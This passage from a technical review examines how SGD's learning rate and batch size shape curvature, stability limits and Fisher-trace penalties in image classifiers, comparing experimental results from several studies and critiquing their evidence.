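Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. The sharpness of a fully connected network settled at 207.8 with the full batch and 190.8 with a batch of 50. For a convolutional network, the figures were about 202 and 131. The gap shrank roughly as B^−1.27, while the formula gives B^−1. Andreyev and Beneventano, however, looked for a power law in batch size across several networks and found none. In Liao and colleagues' runs, the gap was also wider at small learning rates (4.27 at η = 0.005 and 2.29 at η = 0.02), although η is in the numerator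 of the formula. They attribute this to changes in α and β. They could not test the formula's prediction of the gap's absolute size, because α often came out negative when they measured it along the oscillating path.

The loss function also matters. Both sets of experiments mostly used squared error, but image classifiers normally train with cross-entropy. When Liao and colleagues switched the convolutional network to cross-entropy, the sharpness peaked at 85 to 105 and then fell to between 14 and 18, with no clear dependence on batch size. They attribute the fall to the network fitting the small dataset quickly, after which the loss surface flattened. Jastrzębski and colleagues saw a peak of 211 at the same learning rate on CIFAR-10, so classifiers can reach the edge of stability, but they may stay there only briefly.

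Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to each step, changes the stability limit. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and 2(1 + β)/η for large ones, where β is now the momentum coefficient. With η = 0.01 and the common choice β = 0.9, these are 20 and 380, compared with 200 for plain SGD. Momentum damps the oscillation of full-batch descent, so training can stay stable in steeper regions. With small batches it accumulates noise, and at β = 0.9 the limit becomes that of plain SGD with ten times the learning rate. Much practical CIFAR-10 training uses batch sizes between these extremes, where neither formula applies.

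### A limit on the whole spectrum

A limit on the steepest direction says little about a trace, which sums over all directions. Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, show that minibatch noise can make training unstable through many moderate curvatures together. For squared error, a network that they approximate as linear in its parameters becomes unstable when a quantity they call the noise kernel norm reaches 1. If every curvature is far below 2/η, this norm is approximately

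(η/2B) Tr(Θ)

where Θ is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how a change made to fit one example alters the output for another. Its trace equals that of the Gauss-Newton matrix G. With η = 0.1 and B = 10, the limit on the trace is 200. A network with 1,000 directions of curvature 0.2 would reach it, although each of those curvatures is a hundredth of the full-batch limit. On this analysis, instability restrains the trace directly, and the restraint depends on η/B. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, likewise derive a bound on the trace of the Hessian, or on a related norm, for any minimum where SGD is stable.

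Agarwala and Pennington trained a small network on 2,500 handwritten digits with a batch size of 1. At intermediate learning rates, the noise kernel norm rose above 1 and then settled below it. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an estimate of the norm stayed of order 1 while the initial learning rate varied a hundredfold, so the kernel trace must have been much lower at the large learning rates. Test error was lowest when the median estimate was between 0.4 and 0.8, somewhat below the stability limit of 1, whereas full-batch descent does well at its own stability limit.

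Their analysis also suggests that small batches slow the early rise in curvature, most of all for the largest eigenvalues. Small-batch training could then end with lower sharpness without reaching the full-batch stability limit.

### The penalty and the instability compared

The penalty and the stability condition both depend on how much the curvature varies between examples. In the one-direction model, example i has curvature hᵢ and all examples have the same minimum. At distance θ from it, the per-example gradients are hᵢθ, so Γ = s²θ², where s² is the variance of the hᵢ. The penalty (η/4B)Γ pulls the average path towards the minimum and towards regions where the examples have similar curvatures. In the stability condition, the same variance increases the mean squared distance from the minimum, and SGD cannot stay near a minimum where this increase is too large. The penalty has a gradual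 effect at every learning rate, whereas instability has no effect until training reaches a threshold.

| Observation | Penalty account | Instability account |
|---|---|---|
| Larger η lowers gradient noise | Predicts it | Predicts it once training reaches the limit |
| Smaller B lowers Γ | Predicts it, through η/B | Predicts it if curvatures vary between examples |
| Sharpness peaks near 2/η | Does not predict it | Predicts it |
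| The loss rises and falls from step to step | Does not predict it | Predicts it |
| Small steps depart from gradient flow with coefficient η/4 | Predicts it | Does not predict it |
| Shuffling and independent draws give similar test accuracy | Does not predict it | Consistent with it |
| Splitting each update into n smaller steps weakens the benefit | Predicts it | Predicts it |

The small-step expansion stops working where the loss rises from one step to the next. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* (2023) compared several continuous models with gradient descent in a small network at the edge of stability. The flow that includes the gradient penalty predicted that the loss would fall where it rose under gradient descent.

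Geiping and colleagues' SGD baseline was equally accurate with shuffling and with independent draws. This result is easier to reconcile with instability, because the stability condition assumes independent draws.

The n-step experiments of Smith and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the implicit penalty from that of the stability limit, because splitting the steps weakens both. With a full batch, n steps of size η/n are gradient descent at the smaller rate η/n, so the limit on curvature rises from 2/η to 2n/η.

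At a perfect fit, the penalty is zero no matter how sharp the minimum is, but the stability condition depends on curvature and can still rule that minimum out. Before training reaches a perfect fit, the penalty and the stability condition may act mostly on different directions. At the best CIFAR-10 setting of Smith and colleagues, the penalty in Beneventano's analysis starts to weaken at a curvature of about 0.04, while the full-batch limit 2/η is 128. Directions with curvature between these values are penalized less, and only a limit on the whole spectrum would constrain them.

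The two accounts differ most at learning rates too small for training to reach the edge of stability. At these rates, the penalty account predicts a benefit that grows steadily with η, while the instability account predicts almost none. The accuracy measurements in *Can Stability be Detrimental?* fit the instability account. But the explicit penalty of Smith and colleagues raised test accuracy without larger steps. A penalty can therefore produce the benefit, even if large steps in ordinary training help mainly through instability.

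## Early Fisher trace and test accuracy

The break-even experiments showed in 2020 that larger learning rates keep curvature and gradient noise low in early training, but did not establish that this improves test accuracy. In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that large steps hold down the Fisher trace, Tr(F), from the start of training, and that the low trace improves test accuracy. They support this with a correlation across learning rates, and with runs in which they kept the learning rate small and lowered the trace with an explicit penalty.

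### The Fisher explosion

They trained a 44-layer Wide ResNet on TinyImageNet, 100,000 images from ImageNet that they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. With a learning rate of 0.001, Tr(F) rose sharply early in training, which they named a catastrophic Fisher explosion, and the network overfitted badly. The network did much better with a learning rate of 0.0316, the best in a grid search.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether a large learning rate takes the network through the same spike in Tr(F) too quickly for occasional measurements to catch it. They computed Tr(F) at every step in a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, at two learning rates. The run with the larger rate never reached the other run's peak, so a difference in training speed does not explain the result.

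They then compared early Tr(F) with final test accuracy on three datasets. They recorded Tr(F) around the time the training loss fell to a chosen threshold, which roughly coincides with the peak of the trace. Networks with small learning rates learn more slowly, so measuring after a fixed number of epochs would have compared networks at different stages of training. The threshold was 3.5 on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100 (small colour images in 100 classes), and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. A network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of about 6.9 on ImageNet, 4.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on CIFAR-10, so at the threshold the networks had learned something but were far from fitting the data. All runs reached the threshold between the second and seventh epochs.

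| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Runs per rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-26 | 0.007, 0.01, 0.05 | 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-26 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | 32 |

On all three datasets, a lower early Fisher trace was associated with higher test accuracy. The same held on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when the learning rate was fixed at 0.02 and the batch size varied between 100 and 700. Most runs reached at least 99% training accuracy, so the differences in test accuracy were mostly differences in generalisation.

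Each of these comparisons has only three points, because Jastrzębski and colleagues averaged the runs at each setting. Using 32 runs makes a point more precise but does not add another learning rate. The pattern holds across datasets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the plots would look the same if the learning rate lowered the trace and raised accuracy through separate mechanisms.

### The Fisher penalty as an algorithm

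The Fisher penalty lowers the trace at a fixed learning rate by adding a term to the loss of each minibatch:

L̂ₖ(θ) + α‖(1/B) Σᵢ ĝᵢ‖²

Here ĝᵢ is again the gradient for a sampled label, and α sets the strength. One update works as follows.

1. Take a minibatch and compute the ordinary gradient with the true labels.
2. For each image, draw a label at random from the probabilities that the network currently predicts.
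3. Compute the average loss on the drawn labels and take its gradient with respect to θ.
4. Square the length of that gradient, multiply by α, and differentiate the result with respect to θ.
5. Add this to the ordinary gradient and update the parameters.

Steps 2 to 4 need second derivatives, so Jastrzębski and colleagues ran them only once every 10 updates and reused the result in between. An epoch took 9% to 69% longer with the penalty. These timings are rough, since changing only the learning rate altered the time per epoch by up to 50%.

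The penalty uses the squared norm of the minibatch gradient, which averages Tr(F)/B, in place of Tr(F). An experiment tested this substitution by penalising the gradient of a single example in each minibatch. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.7%, compared with 80.0% for the minibatch version, and Tr(F) peaked at 24.2, compared with 21.4. The values of α searched for the single-example version were 100 times smaller, as expected from the factor of 1/B with B = 128. Recomputing the penalty at every step also gave about 80% test accuracy.

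### Four penalties at a learning rate that is too small

Jastrzębski and colleagues compared the Fisher penalty with three others. The gradient-norm penalty, which Smith and colleagues had derived, uses the true labels. The random-label penalty draws labels uniformly from all classes, so it is nearly the same as the Fisher penalty early in training, when the network's predictions are close to uniform. The input-gradient penalty penalizes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which discourages predictions that change sharply with small changes in the image.

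They applied each penalty at a learning rate 30 times smaller than the best one on TinyImageNet and 10 times smaller elsewhere. On the CIFAR datasets they left out random crops and flips so that the runs with small learning rates could fit the training set. They tuned the strength of each penalty on held-out images. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Small rate | Small rate + Fisher | Small rate + random labels | Small rate + gradient norm | Small rate + input gradient | Best rate |
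|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 52.57 | 56.73 | 55.41 | 56.44 | 52.79 | 54.67 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 58.51 | 66.41 | 66.39 | 64.42 | 62.12 | 66.09 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 36.86 | 49.87 | 48.26 | 47.35 | 45.26 | 45.86 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.38 | 57.05 | 58.15 | 57.68 | 58.68 | 53.96 |
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 71.32 | 79.66 | 79.76 | 75.73 | 75.68 | 76.94 |

Test accuracy was 2.1 to 9.0 points lower with the small learning rate than with the best one, although every network still reached about 100% training accuracy. The Fisher penalty closed this gap in all five settings, with test accuracy 0.3 to 4.0 points above that of the best learning rate. The random-label penalty also beat the best learning rate in all five. The gradient-norm penalty did so in three, but fell short by 1.7 points on DenseNet and 1.2 points on the small CNN. The input-gradient penalty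 gave the highest accuracy of any method for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, but was below the best learning rate in the other four settings.

These accuracies have no error bars, so a difference such as 66.41 against 66.39 is not meaningful. Jastrzębski and colleagues also mostly tried 10 values of the penalty strength but only five learning rates, so some of the penalties' margin over the best learning rate may come from the finer search.

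The penalty does not always seem to work in the same way as large steps. On TinyImageNet, the best learning rate reached 99.8% training accuracy, while the Fisher penalty reached only 81.1%. The small CNN stopped at 93.8% with the penalty. In these networks the penalty kept the model from fitting part of the training set, and Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute much of its benefit to slower learning of mislabelled images. A large learning rate helped while still allowing a nearly perfect fit. DenseNet and the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 are cleaner tests, because both kept training accuracy above 99.9% with the penalty.

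Jastrzębski and colleagues argue that the Fisher penalty's advantage over the gradient-norm penalty supports their view that instability in early training causes the effect. This is weak evidence, because the experiment compares two penalties added to the loss at a small learning rate and doesn't show how large steps alone affect the trace.

### Accuracy against the peak of the trace

If large learning rates raised accuracy only by lowering the peak of Tr(F), then a run with a lower peak should be more accurate, whatever lowered the peak. Jastrzębski and colleagues report the peak Tr(F) of each run for the four CIFAR settings.

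| Peak of Tr(F) | Small rate | Small rate + Fisher | Small rate + random labels | Small rate + gradient norm | Small rate + input gradient | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 98.2 | 66.2 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 83.6 | 24.7 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 148.2 | 64.9 | 63.0 | 58.5 | 103.0 | 50.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 91.4 | 56.5 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 26.2 |
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 19.6 | 25.4 | 25.0 | 48.0 | 24.2 |

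In every row, the run with the small learning rate and no penalty has the highest peak Fisher trace and the lowest test accuracy, as the account predicts. Every penalty lowered the peak and raised accuracy.

The other runs don't follow the pattern. On DenseNet, the Fisher penalty matched the accuracy of the best learning rate, although its peak Fisher trace was 66, against 25 for the best rate. On VGG-11, the gradient-norm penalty had a lower peak than the Fisher penalty (59 against 65) but also a lower accuracy (47.4% against 49.9%). Across the best rate, the gradient-norm penalty, the random-label penalty and the Fisher penalty on VGG-11, accuracy rose with the peak, the reverse of the pattern. The input-gradient penalty had twice the peak of the best rate there and came within 0.6 points of its accuracy.

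The rank correlation between low peak trace and high test accuracy is 1 if ordering the runs from lowest to highest peak also orders them from most to least accurate, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Over all six runs, it is 0.54 for DenseNet, 0.43 for VGG-11, 0.26 for the Wide ResNet and 0.66 for the small CNN. Without the unpenalised small-rate run, it falls to 0.2, 0, −0.3 and 0.4, respectively. The peak of the trace therefore identifies the unpenalised small-rate run as the one that does badly, but is a poor guide to the order of the others.

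Several explanations fit this result. The trace might do harm only above some threshold, so lowering it below that would not help. The peak might also be a poor summary of the trace, because a penalty acts throughout training while the learning rate falls in steps. Or the penalties might raise accuracy partly in a way unrelated to the trace. A sharper test would be to tune each penalty until its peak trace matched that of the best learning rate, and then compare accuracies. Jastrzębski and colleagues tuned for validation accuracy, so the peaks differ between methods.

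### The penalty at the best learning rate

If a large learning rate already penalizes the Fisher trace, an explicit penalty should add little. Jastrzębski and colleagues added the Fisher penalty at the best learning rate, this time with standard data augmentation in every setting.

| Network and dataset | Best rate | With Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, TinyImageNet | 54.70% | 60.00% |
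| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.41% | 74.19% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 59.82% | 65.08% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 71.53% |
| Small CNN, CIFAR-10 | 87.16% | 87.52% |

The differences on DenseNet and the small CNN are smaller than the spread between runs, which was 0.5 points for both. The gains of about five points on TinyImageNet and VGG-11 are too large to fit the idea that the best learning rate already gives the whole benefit. Smith and colleagues saw something similar on Fashion-MNIST, and instability may limit how strong the implicit penalty can get here too.

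### When the penalty has to start

If the early phase matters most, a penalty that starts late should help less. Jastrzębski and colleagues switched on the Fisher penalty after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 epochs while training four networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Starting late gave significantly lower accuracy, and the penalty no longer closed the gap to training with the best learning rate. A short delay seemed to help slightly, which they link to the common practice of raising the learning rate gradually at the start.

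Less time under the penalty is unlikely to explain the lost accuracy, because the runs typically lasted 300 epochs and even a penalty that started at epoch 64 applied for most of training. The late penalty may instead have had little effect because Tr(F) was already small. A network trained with a small learning rate soon fits its training images, and Tr(F) shrinks as the predictions become certain. So the experiment shows that the penalty must act before the network has fitted the data, but it doesn't show that the height of the early spike determines the final accuracy.

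Liu and Gurevych (2024) found a smaller effect in an independent test, reported in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.001, and the Fisher penalty raised test accuracy from 84.45% to 85.39%, averaged over four runs. Unlike Jastrzębski and colleagues in their small-rate runs, they used data augmentation, which reduced overfitting in the network without the penalty and left less room for improvement. When they delayed the penalty by about 2,000 steps, or five epochs, accuracy was still between 84.98% and 85.22%. The delay improved accuracy on images corrupted with blur, noise and other distortions. The best time to start the penalty was between steps 1,000 and 3,000.

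An early penalty can do harm with adaptive optimisers, which scale each parameter's step by running averages of its past gradients. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?*, found that penalising the gradient norm made these averages unstable at the start of training, particularly while the learning rate was still warming up. Phasing the penalty in gradually avoided the problem and improved Vision Transformer image classifiers on CIFAR-10 by up to 3% over the same penalty at constant strength. Applying a gradient penalty as early as possible is therefore not always best, though this does not contradict the results with plain SGD.

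### Large batches

A larger batch should have much the same effect as a smaller learning rate, because both reduce η/B. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained the small CNN on CIFAR-10 with a batch 10 times larger at the same learning rate. Test accuracy fell from 76.94% to 73.7%, and Tr(F) rose much higher early in training than with the small batch. They then halved the learning rate to keep training stable, which gave 73.59% without a penalty. Adding the Fisher penalty at every step, computed on the first 128 examples of each batch, raised accuracy to 78.7%, above that of the small batch without a penalty.

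This was a preliminary test on one small network. In 2022, Novack and colleagues ran a much broader one, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN (photographed house numbers) with batch sizes of 128 and 5,120. Every run had 50,000 updates, so on CIFAR the large-batch runs made about 40 times as many passes through the data. The researchers used no momentum or weight decay, and they tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method.

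They split each large batch into 40 micro-batches of 128 examples, computed the gradient of each, and penalised the average squared norm. With true labels this is the gradient-norm penalty that Geiping and colleagues had used, and with labels drawn from the model it is the Fisher penalty. On Tiny-ImageNet they penalised only one micro-batch per update to save computing time. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

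| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 128 | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Batch of 5,120 | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| Gradient-norm penalty added | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
| Fisher penalty added | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |
| Average-Jacobian penalty added | 90.41 | 65.95 | 22.86 | 91.76 |
| Random-Jacobian penalty added | 90.46 | 66.41 | 26.07 | 92.08 |

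The Fisher penalty raised the large batch's accuracy to that of the small batch on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN, and recovered about three quarters of the gap on CIFAR-10. The gradient-norm penalty recovered between 72% and 85% of the gap on every dataset. With momentum, weight decay and a decaying learning rate on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.59% for the small batch, 67.47% for the large batch, and 72.53% for the large batch with the Fisher penalty. A VGG-11 without batch normalisation gave similar results on CIFAR-10, with 78.19% for the small batch, 73.90% for the large batch, and 79.10% for the large batch with the Fisher penalty.

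Novack and colleagues also tracked the micro-batch gradient norm during training. With the large batch, it spiked early and then fell well below its level in small-batch training. The Fisher penalty kept it close to the small-batch curve throughout. The gradient-norm penalty removed the spike, but the norm later collapsed to much smaller values, and accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly. The two penalties differ only in their labels, so this is the clearest evidence that drawing labels from the model matters in practice.

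### Penalising the Jacobian alone

The gradient for one example is the product of the Jacobian, which describes how each class score changes with each parameter, and the output gradient, which describes how the loss changes with each score. For cross-entropy, the output gradient is the error in the predicted probabilities. Jastrzębski and colleagues had suggested that the gradient-norm penalty helps because it shrinks the Jacobian, which is also a factor in Tr(F). If so, penalizing the Jacobian alone should help too.

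Novack and colleagues tried two such penalties. One weights every class equally, and the other weights the classes by a random vector redrawn for each micro-batch. Neither recovered more than a fifth of the gap on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet both did worse than no penalty. On SVHN they recovered 42% and 52%. Novack and colleagues conclude that the output gradient may be essential, because it gives more weight to the classes and examples that the network is getting wrong.

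The two Jacobian penalties may not be a fair test of that idea. The penalty with equal weights acts on the gradient of the average score, which has no influence on the predictions because adding the same number to all the scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The penalty with a random vector uses the same vector for all 128 examples in a micro-batch, so the contributions of different examples do not cancel as they do when each example has its own sampled label. Their failure shows that not every penalty on sensitivity to the parameters works, but it is weaker evidence that the size of the Jacobian is unimportant.

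### How large a micro-batch can be

Smith and colleagues expected a gradient penalty to lose its benefit when the micro-batch is almost as large as the batch. Novack and colleagues tested this with micro-batches of 2,560, half the size of the large batch, and retuned the learning rate and penalty strength.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Batch of 128 | 71.01% | 39.64% |
| Batch of 5,120, no penalty | 66.45% | 27.71% |
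| Gradient norm, micro-batches of 128 | 70.22% | 37.78% |
| Gradient norm, micro-batches of 2,560 | 64.23% | 31.96% |
| Fisher, micro-batches of 128 | 71.19% | 40.25% |
| Fisher, micro-batches of 2,560 | 65.44% | 37.71% |

On CIFAR-100, both penalties lost all their benefit. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gradient-norm penalty kept about 42% of its gain and the Fisher penalty kept about 80%. A VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10 with the gradient-norm penalty reached a test accuracy of 76.89% with micro-batches of 100, 75.19% with 1,000 and 75.11% with 2,500.

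The penalties with true and sampled labels should respond differently to micro-batch size. With true labels, the squared norm includes the full gradient, which dominates in a large micro-batch. Raising the penalty strength scales the full-gradient and noise parts equally, so it can't restore the ratio between them in a smaller micro-batch. With sampled labels, the full gradient is absent, so going from 128 to 2,560 examples only makes the penalty 20 times weaker, and a strength 20 times higher should compensate.

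The strengths Novack and colleagues settled on fit this reasoning. On Tiny-ImageNet they raised the strength of the Fisher penalty from 0.01 to 0.1, which left the penalty with half its former effect. On CIFAR-100 they kept the strength at 0.01, which left the penalty with a twentieth of its former effect. The penalty may therefore have failed on CIFAR-100 because it was too weak, not because of a limit of the method. Stronger penalties may not have worked either, since an estimate from two micro-batches per update is noisier than one from 40. Either way, these runs do not show that the Fisher penalty needs small micro-batches in principle.

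### Matching accuracy without matching the gradient norm

Training with the Fisher penalty produces gradient norms that closely match those of small-batch training, which suggests that a network needs this pattern of norms to generalise well. Novack and colleagues looked for a counterexample using gradient grafting, which takes the direction of each update from one method and its length from another. They kept the direction of the large-batch gradient and set the length to the gradient norm of one micro-batch, or to the norm recorded at the same step in a separate small-batch run. A third variant, normalised gradient descent, gives every step the same length.

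| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | Length from micro-batch | Length from separate run | Fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.33% | 89.99% | 92.16% | 92.12% | 92.10% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 89.56% | 86.97% | 89.06% | 88.65% | 89.39% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 71.21% | 66.17% | 68.4% | 68.3% | 66.83% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 64.26% | 55.94% | 63.48% | 59.71% | 58.05% |

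On CIFAR-10 all three variants came within one point of small-batch accuracy, although their gradient norms during training did not resemble those of the small batch. A network can therefore generalise well without the gradient-norm pattern that the Fisher penalty reproduces. On CIFAR-100 most variants recovered less than half of the gap, except for VGG-16 when the length came from a micro-batch.

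Grafted updates are longer than ordinary large-batch updates at the same learning rate, because the gradient of a micro-batch is on average longer than that of the whole batch. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore consistent with a benefit from longer steps that does not come from a change in the gradient norm.

Novack and colleagues conclude from the contrast between the two datasets that a result on CIFAR-10 alone is poor support for a theory. Adding noise to large-batch training, with each draw partly cancelling the previous one, had reportedly beaten small-batch training on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, their best attempt with this method reached 67.54%, compared with 71.21% for small-batch training. Much of the evidence for the penalty account, including the main experiments of Smith and colleagues and of Geiping and colleagues, comes from CIFAR-10. The Fisher penalty has broader support, since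 it also worked on CIFAR-100, SVHN and two versions of TinyImageNet.

### Where the early trace fails as a predictor

All of these experiments change the training procedure but not the data. Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, changed the data by training networks on several tasks at once, which helps some tasks and hurts others compared with training on each task separately. The gains and losses appeared within a few epochs, so an early measurement might have explained them. Mueller et al. compared the change in accuracy with the change in the early peak of Tr(F), measured as the average of its 20 highest values.

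Early Fisher trace did not reliably track test accuracy when tasks were trained together. In an experiment that split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each, all three tasks with significant gains had a higher early peak than in separate training, and two of the four tasks with significant losses had a lower one. Another experiment trained on half of Fashion-MNIST and used the other half as a second task, with either correct or shuffled labels. Correct labels raised accuracy on the first half and shuffled labels lowered it, yet in both cases the early trace was no higher than in separate training. Gradient covariance and sharpness did not track accuracy either.

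Many of the changes in Tr(F) across the CIFAR-100 tasks were within the noise, and adding a task gives the network new information as well as altering its path. The study therefore does not test the effect of learning rates. It does show that a low early trace does not always indicate good generalisation, even when the difference in accuracy arises early.

Liu and Gurevych found a similar limit with images from a different distribution. They froze most layers of a network and released them one block at a time, which raised Tr(F) early in training. Accuracy on corrupted handwritten digits nevertheless rose from 33% to 54%, while accuracy on clean digits barely changed. They divided the trace by the number of trainable parameters, so freezing layers also changes the measure. They conclude that the early trace may not indicate how well a network performs on shifted data, but that the point at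 which it stabilizes is useful for deciding when to release layers.

These direct tests date from 2021 to 2024, and work in 2026 has looked at which directions in parameter space carry the Fisher information. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained vision models on CIFAR-10 with noisy examples that the models could learn only by memorising them. Projecting the weights onto the top eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix separated performance on the general task from memorisation of the noisy examples. The trace adds up all directions, so two networks with the same trace could differ in how much they have memorised.

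A low Fisher-based measure can also accompany poor accuracy when the learning rate is too high. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 lowered test accuracy from 80.7% to 60.9%, while a sharpness measure based on the Fisher matrix kept falling. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

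## Why a smaller trace could help: wrong labels and dependence on the sample

Gradient penalties raised test accuracy in most of the experiments with small learning rates, but this does not explain why smaller per-example gradients should help on new images. In 2021 Jastrzębski and colleagues argued that penalising these gradients slows memorisation of wrongly labelled training images. In December 2025 Lan and colleagues argued that low gradient variance makes the final parameters depend less on which examples were in the training set.

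### How a penalty could slow memorisation

To fit a photograph of a cat labelled "truck", a network has to learn something specific to that photograph, which may make its predictions for other cats worse. Standard datasets contain such errors, and CIFAR-100 has many, so slower memorisation could help even when nobody has added wrong labels on purpose.

The argument that a penalty on Tr(F) slows memorisation has three premises:

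1. A gradient step on one example lowers its loss by about η times the squared norm of its gradient. This is the first-order expansion ℓ(θ − ηg) ≈ ℓ(θ) − η‖g‖².
2. If an example's label is random and the network gives every class the same probability, the expected squared norm of its gradient equals its contribution to Tr(F). This is because a model that is still guessing also draws its labels uniformly.
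3. Randomly labelled examples contribute far more to Tr(F) than correctly labelled ones, because the network learns the correctly labelled ones earlier.

If all three hold, the penalty mostly shrinks the gradients of the randomly labelled examples, and so slows their learning most.

### Steps on a whole minibatch

The formula η‖g‖² is right for a step on one example alone. When B examples share a step, the loss of example i falls by

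η gᵢ·∇L̂ = (η/B)(‖gᵢ‖² + Σⱼ gᵢ·gⱼ)

where j runs over the other examples in the minibatch. In the earlier toy case with gradients of 11 and −9, separate steps would lower the two losses by 121η and 81η. A joint step follows the average gradient of 1, so it lowers one loss by 11η and raises the other by 9η.

The squared norm matters most for examples that the rest of the batch doesn't help the network fit. The gradients of other cat images help it fit a correctly labelled cat, but fitting a cat labelled "truck" depends mainly on that image's own gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that, early in training, the gradients of the wrongly and correctly labelled images even pointed in partly opposite directions.

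Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on addition modulo 113 with some of the answers replaced by random ones, using the full batch at every step. At the start, the networks fitted the wrong answers sooner than the right ones. The gradients of the two groups partly conflicted, but each step lowered both losses, and the loss per example fell more in the wrongly labelled group, which was smaller. Liu and Lu expect small batches to weaken this effect, because a step that fits the wrong labels in one batch generally does not help fit those in the next.

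They report the same order on MNIST, but those figures do not show memorisation. With 5% wrong labels, the network's predictions after one epoch, which was a single update, matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. A network that put 97% of images in the wrong class, regardless of their given labels, would match about 10.8% of random wrong labels by chance.

### When the network stops guessing

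The match between gradient norm and Fisher trace depends on uniform predictions. Suppose half the labels in CIFAR-100 are random. A network that has learned the classes but has not memorised individual images should give an image's true class a probability of 0.505 and each of the other 99 classes a probability of 0.005. The table gives the squared length of the output gradient, the part of the gradient that depends on the label.

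| Probability of the class in the picture | Correct label | Wrong label | Label drawn from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (guessing) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.505 (classes learned) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 (confident) | 0.01 | 1.81 | 0.19 |

The last column is the image's contribution to the Fisher trace, leaving aside the Jacobian. It matches the wrong-label column only while the network is guessing. Once the network is confident, a wrong label produces a squared gradient nearly ten times as large as the image's contribution to the trace.

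The last column also doesn't depend on the training label. A cat labelled "truck" and a cat labelled "cat" contribute equally to Tr(F) until the network starts to fit individual images. The third premise therefore cannot hold at the beginning of training, when the second does. For both to hold, the network would have to fit the correctly labelled cats closely while still guessing on the mislabelled ones.

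*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) showed that networks trained with SGD learn patterns before they memorise, even when the training set contains noisy examples. This supports the argument's assumption about the order of learning, but it does not show that the mislabelled images dominate the trace.

A penalty on Tr(F) could still obstruct memorisation in a way the original argument leaves out. To adopt a wrong label, a confident network has to shift probability from one class to another. Halfway, with 0.5 on each class, the value in the last column would be 0.5, more than twice its value at 0.9, so the penalty would oppose the change. The gradient-norm penalty works less well here because it uses the training labels, and a network can shrink the gradient of a wrong label by fitting it. This may be one reason the Fisher penalty often did better.

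As the network learns the classes, the correctly labelled images lose their influence on the gradient and the wrongly labelled ones come to dominate it. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) concludes that avoiding memorisation requires both keeping the clean examples' contribution to the gradient large and neutralising that of the wrong labels. Learning the wrong labels more slowly addresses only the second requirement.

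### Experiments with random labels

Jastrzębski and colleagues replaced the labels of 25% or 50% of the CIFAR-100 training images with labels drawn uniformly from all classes. These labels stayed fixed, whereas theoretical work on the Hessian trace uses label noise that is redrawn during training. They trained a VGG-11 and a ResNet (the paper lists its depth as 32, 50 or 52 layers) without weight decay. For comparison they also used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent at the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

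| Random labels | Network | No penalty | Mixup | Fisher penalty | Random-label penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | VGG-11 | 41.74 | 52.31 | 60.18 | 58.46 |
| 25% | ResNet | 53.30 | 61.61 | 58.31 | 57.60 |
| 50% | VGG-11 | 30.05 | 39.15 | 51.33 | 50.33 |
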